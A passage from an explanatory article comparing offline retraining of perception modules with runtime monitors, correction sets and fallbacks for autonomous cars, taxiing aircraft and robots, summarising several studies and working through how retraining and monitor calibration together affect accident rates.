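Miao and colleagues learned the sets from data because calculating them directly was too complex. They collected 5,000 pairs of true states and module outputs in a driving simulator and used them to train a Bayesian neural network. The network's prediction can vary each time it runs on the same module output, so running it repeatedly produces a set of possible states.

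Tests of the correction covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without the correction, the car was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction also made it safe in 33 of the other 45. Completion times in those 33 scenarios averaged 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. The paper appeared on arXiv in September 2026, but the results are older, since a copy existed by September 2024.

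Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to gaps in the learned sets, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time on separate test data. The correction's success also seems to have depended on the controller. Each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe scenarios without the correction. The correction made all 15 safe for one controller, 12 for another and six for the third. An engineer who tested the correction with only one controller could have reached a very different conclusion about how well it works.

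### How offline and runtime methods compare

Runtime methods still need offline evidence. The robust controller needs an error bound, the monitor needs recorded faults and a fallback that engineers have shown to be safe, and the correction needs a set of possible states for each output. All of these come from data with ground truth or from assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings.

The methods differ in when they incur their costs and in what they can do about an error on the road.

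| | Offline robustification | Runtime guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Deployment waits for retraining and tests | The system must respond before it is too late |
| Computing cost | Mostly before deployment | Extra work at every step |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The module may fail without warning | A monitor may detect some failures |
| Lost performance | Retraining can weaken old abilities | Larger margins, slower driving or unnecessary stops |
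| False assumption | The system may fail more often than in tests | The protection may fail without warning |

Even small monitoring delays can matter. The braking car has a 5 m margin, so at 20 m/s a monitor that takes a quarter of a second to respond uses up all of it. In the taxiing study, running the detector and its fallback cut the system's update rate from 33 to 25 times a second. At 5 m/s, the aircraft moves 20 cm between updates instead of 15 cm. This was acceptable for taxiing, but the same delay would matter more at highway speed.

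The best argument for runtime protection is that engineers can't anticipate every failure. Retraining also requires access to the network and suitable training data, which a company that buys a finished module may not have, whereas a monitor can treat the module as a black box. The strength of the monitor's guarantee depends on the number of calibration runs, not on the size of the network.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) extend this approach to systems that never produce an explicit state estimate. They use recent camera images to predict the probability that a vehicle will stay safe over the next several frames. They argue that offline verification scales poorly to vision systems because it requires a detailed model of perception.

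Mao and colleagues calibrate the predicted probabilities to match how often the vehicle stays safe. They also adapt the part of the system that judges safety to new conditions, without new labels. In tests that included simulated driving and small physical race cars, they report that this kept accuracy high and substantially reduced false positives when conditions changed. However, adapting without labels can't handle some changes, such as the move to a city with smaller vehicles.

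*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares camera images with reference images instead of using state estimates. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes usually have similar embeddings. Engineers can then write rules such as "the gripper holds the object until it reaches the box" using reference images of a gripper holding an object.

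In one example, the monitor checks that a robot has not grasped an object. It raises an alarm when the distance from the reference images exceeds 0.409. Over four steps the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the alarm comes at the last step, when the robot has already grasped the object. To prevent a violation, engineers would need an earlier warning and a safe response to it.

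Kapoor and colleagues argue that monitoring can provide rigorous assurance without an exhaustive offline analysis. But engineers still have to choose the reference images and calibrate the limits before deployment.

Improving the module matters most when there is no good fallback. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but a car that stops in a highway lane may cause a collision. Even with a safe fallback, the system needs a working module to do its job. If the module fails in every rainstorm, a perfect monitor will keep the aircraft on the runway, but the aircraft will never finish taxiing in the rain. The taxiing system with the calibrated monitor can't return to normal operation after an alarm.

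### Using both

Engineers can retrain the module on the failures they can find before deployment and use a monitor for those that remain. Chakraborty and colleagues used the same unsafe states to retrain TaxiNet and to train its failure detector. They reported the results separately, so the study doesn't show how well the two methods would work together.

Offline training can also make runtime protection fast enough to use. A robot may be some distance from an obstacle but moving too fast to avoid it. Calculating which states still allow the robot to avoid a collision is too slow to repeat for every new scene. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks on these calculations in advance. While the robot moves, its controller uses the networks' output to stay out of states where a collision would be inevitable.

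Most of Derajić's networks start with the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and can only subtract from it. Even when badly trained, these networks therefore can't mark the inside of a detected obstacle as safe. However, this protection still depends on the perception module, because it doesn't cover obstacles the robot fails to detect.

A simple calculation shows how the two approaches affect each other. Suppose the module has a serious fault in 1% of trips, the monitor misses 5% of these faults, and the fallback fails in 2% of the cases where the monitor responds. If every missed fault causes an accident, the accident rate is

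0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.07%.

If retraining halves the number of faults and nothing else changes, the accident rate also halves, to about 0.035%, and the vehicle uses its fallback less often.

But retraining may mostly remove the obvious faults, leaving those that are harder to detect. If the monitor now misses 15% of the remaining faults, the accident rate is

0.005 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02) ≈ 0.08%.

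The module is better, but the whole system is slightly less safe than before. Engineers therefore need to recalibrate the monitor after they retrain the module. Recalibration gets harder as the module improves, because faults become rarer. Collecting the 20 faults needed for a 5% limit takes about 2,000 trips if faults occur in 1% of trips, and about 4,000 if they occur in 0.5%. Engineers can collect them in fewer trips by deliberately testing the system in conditions where faults are more common.
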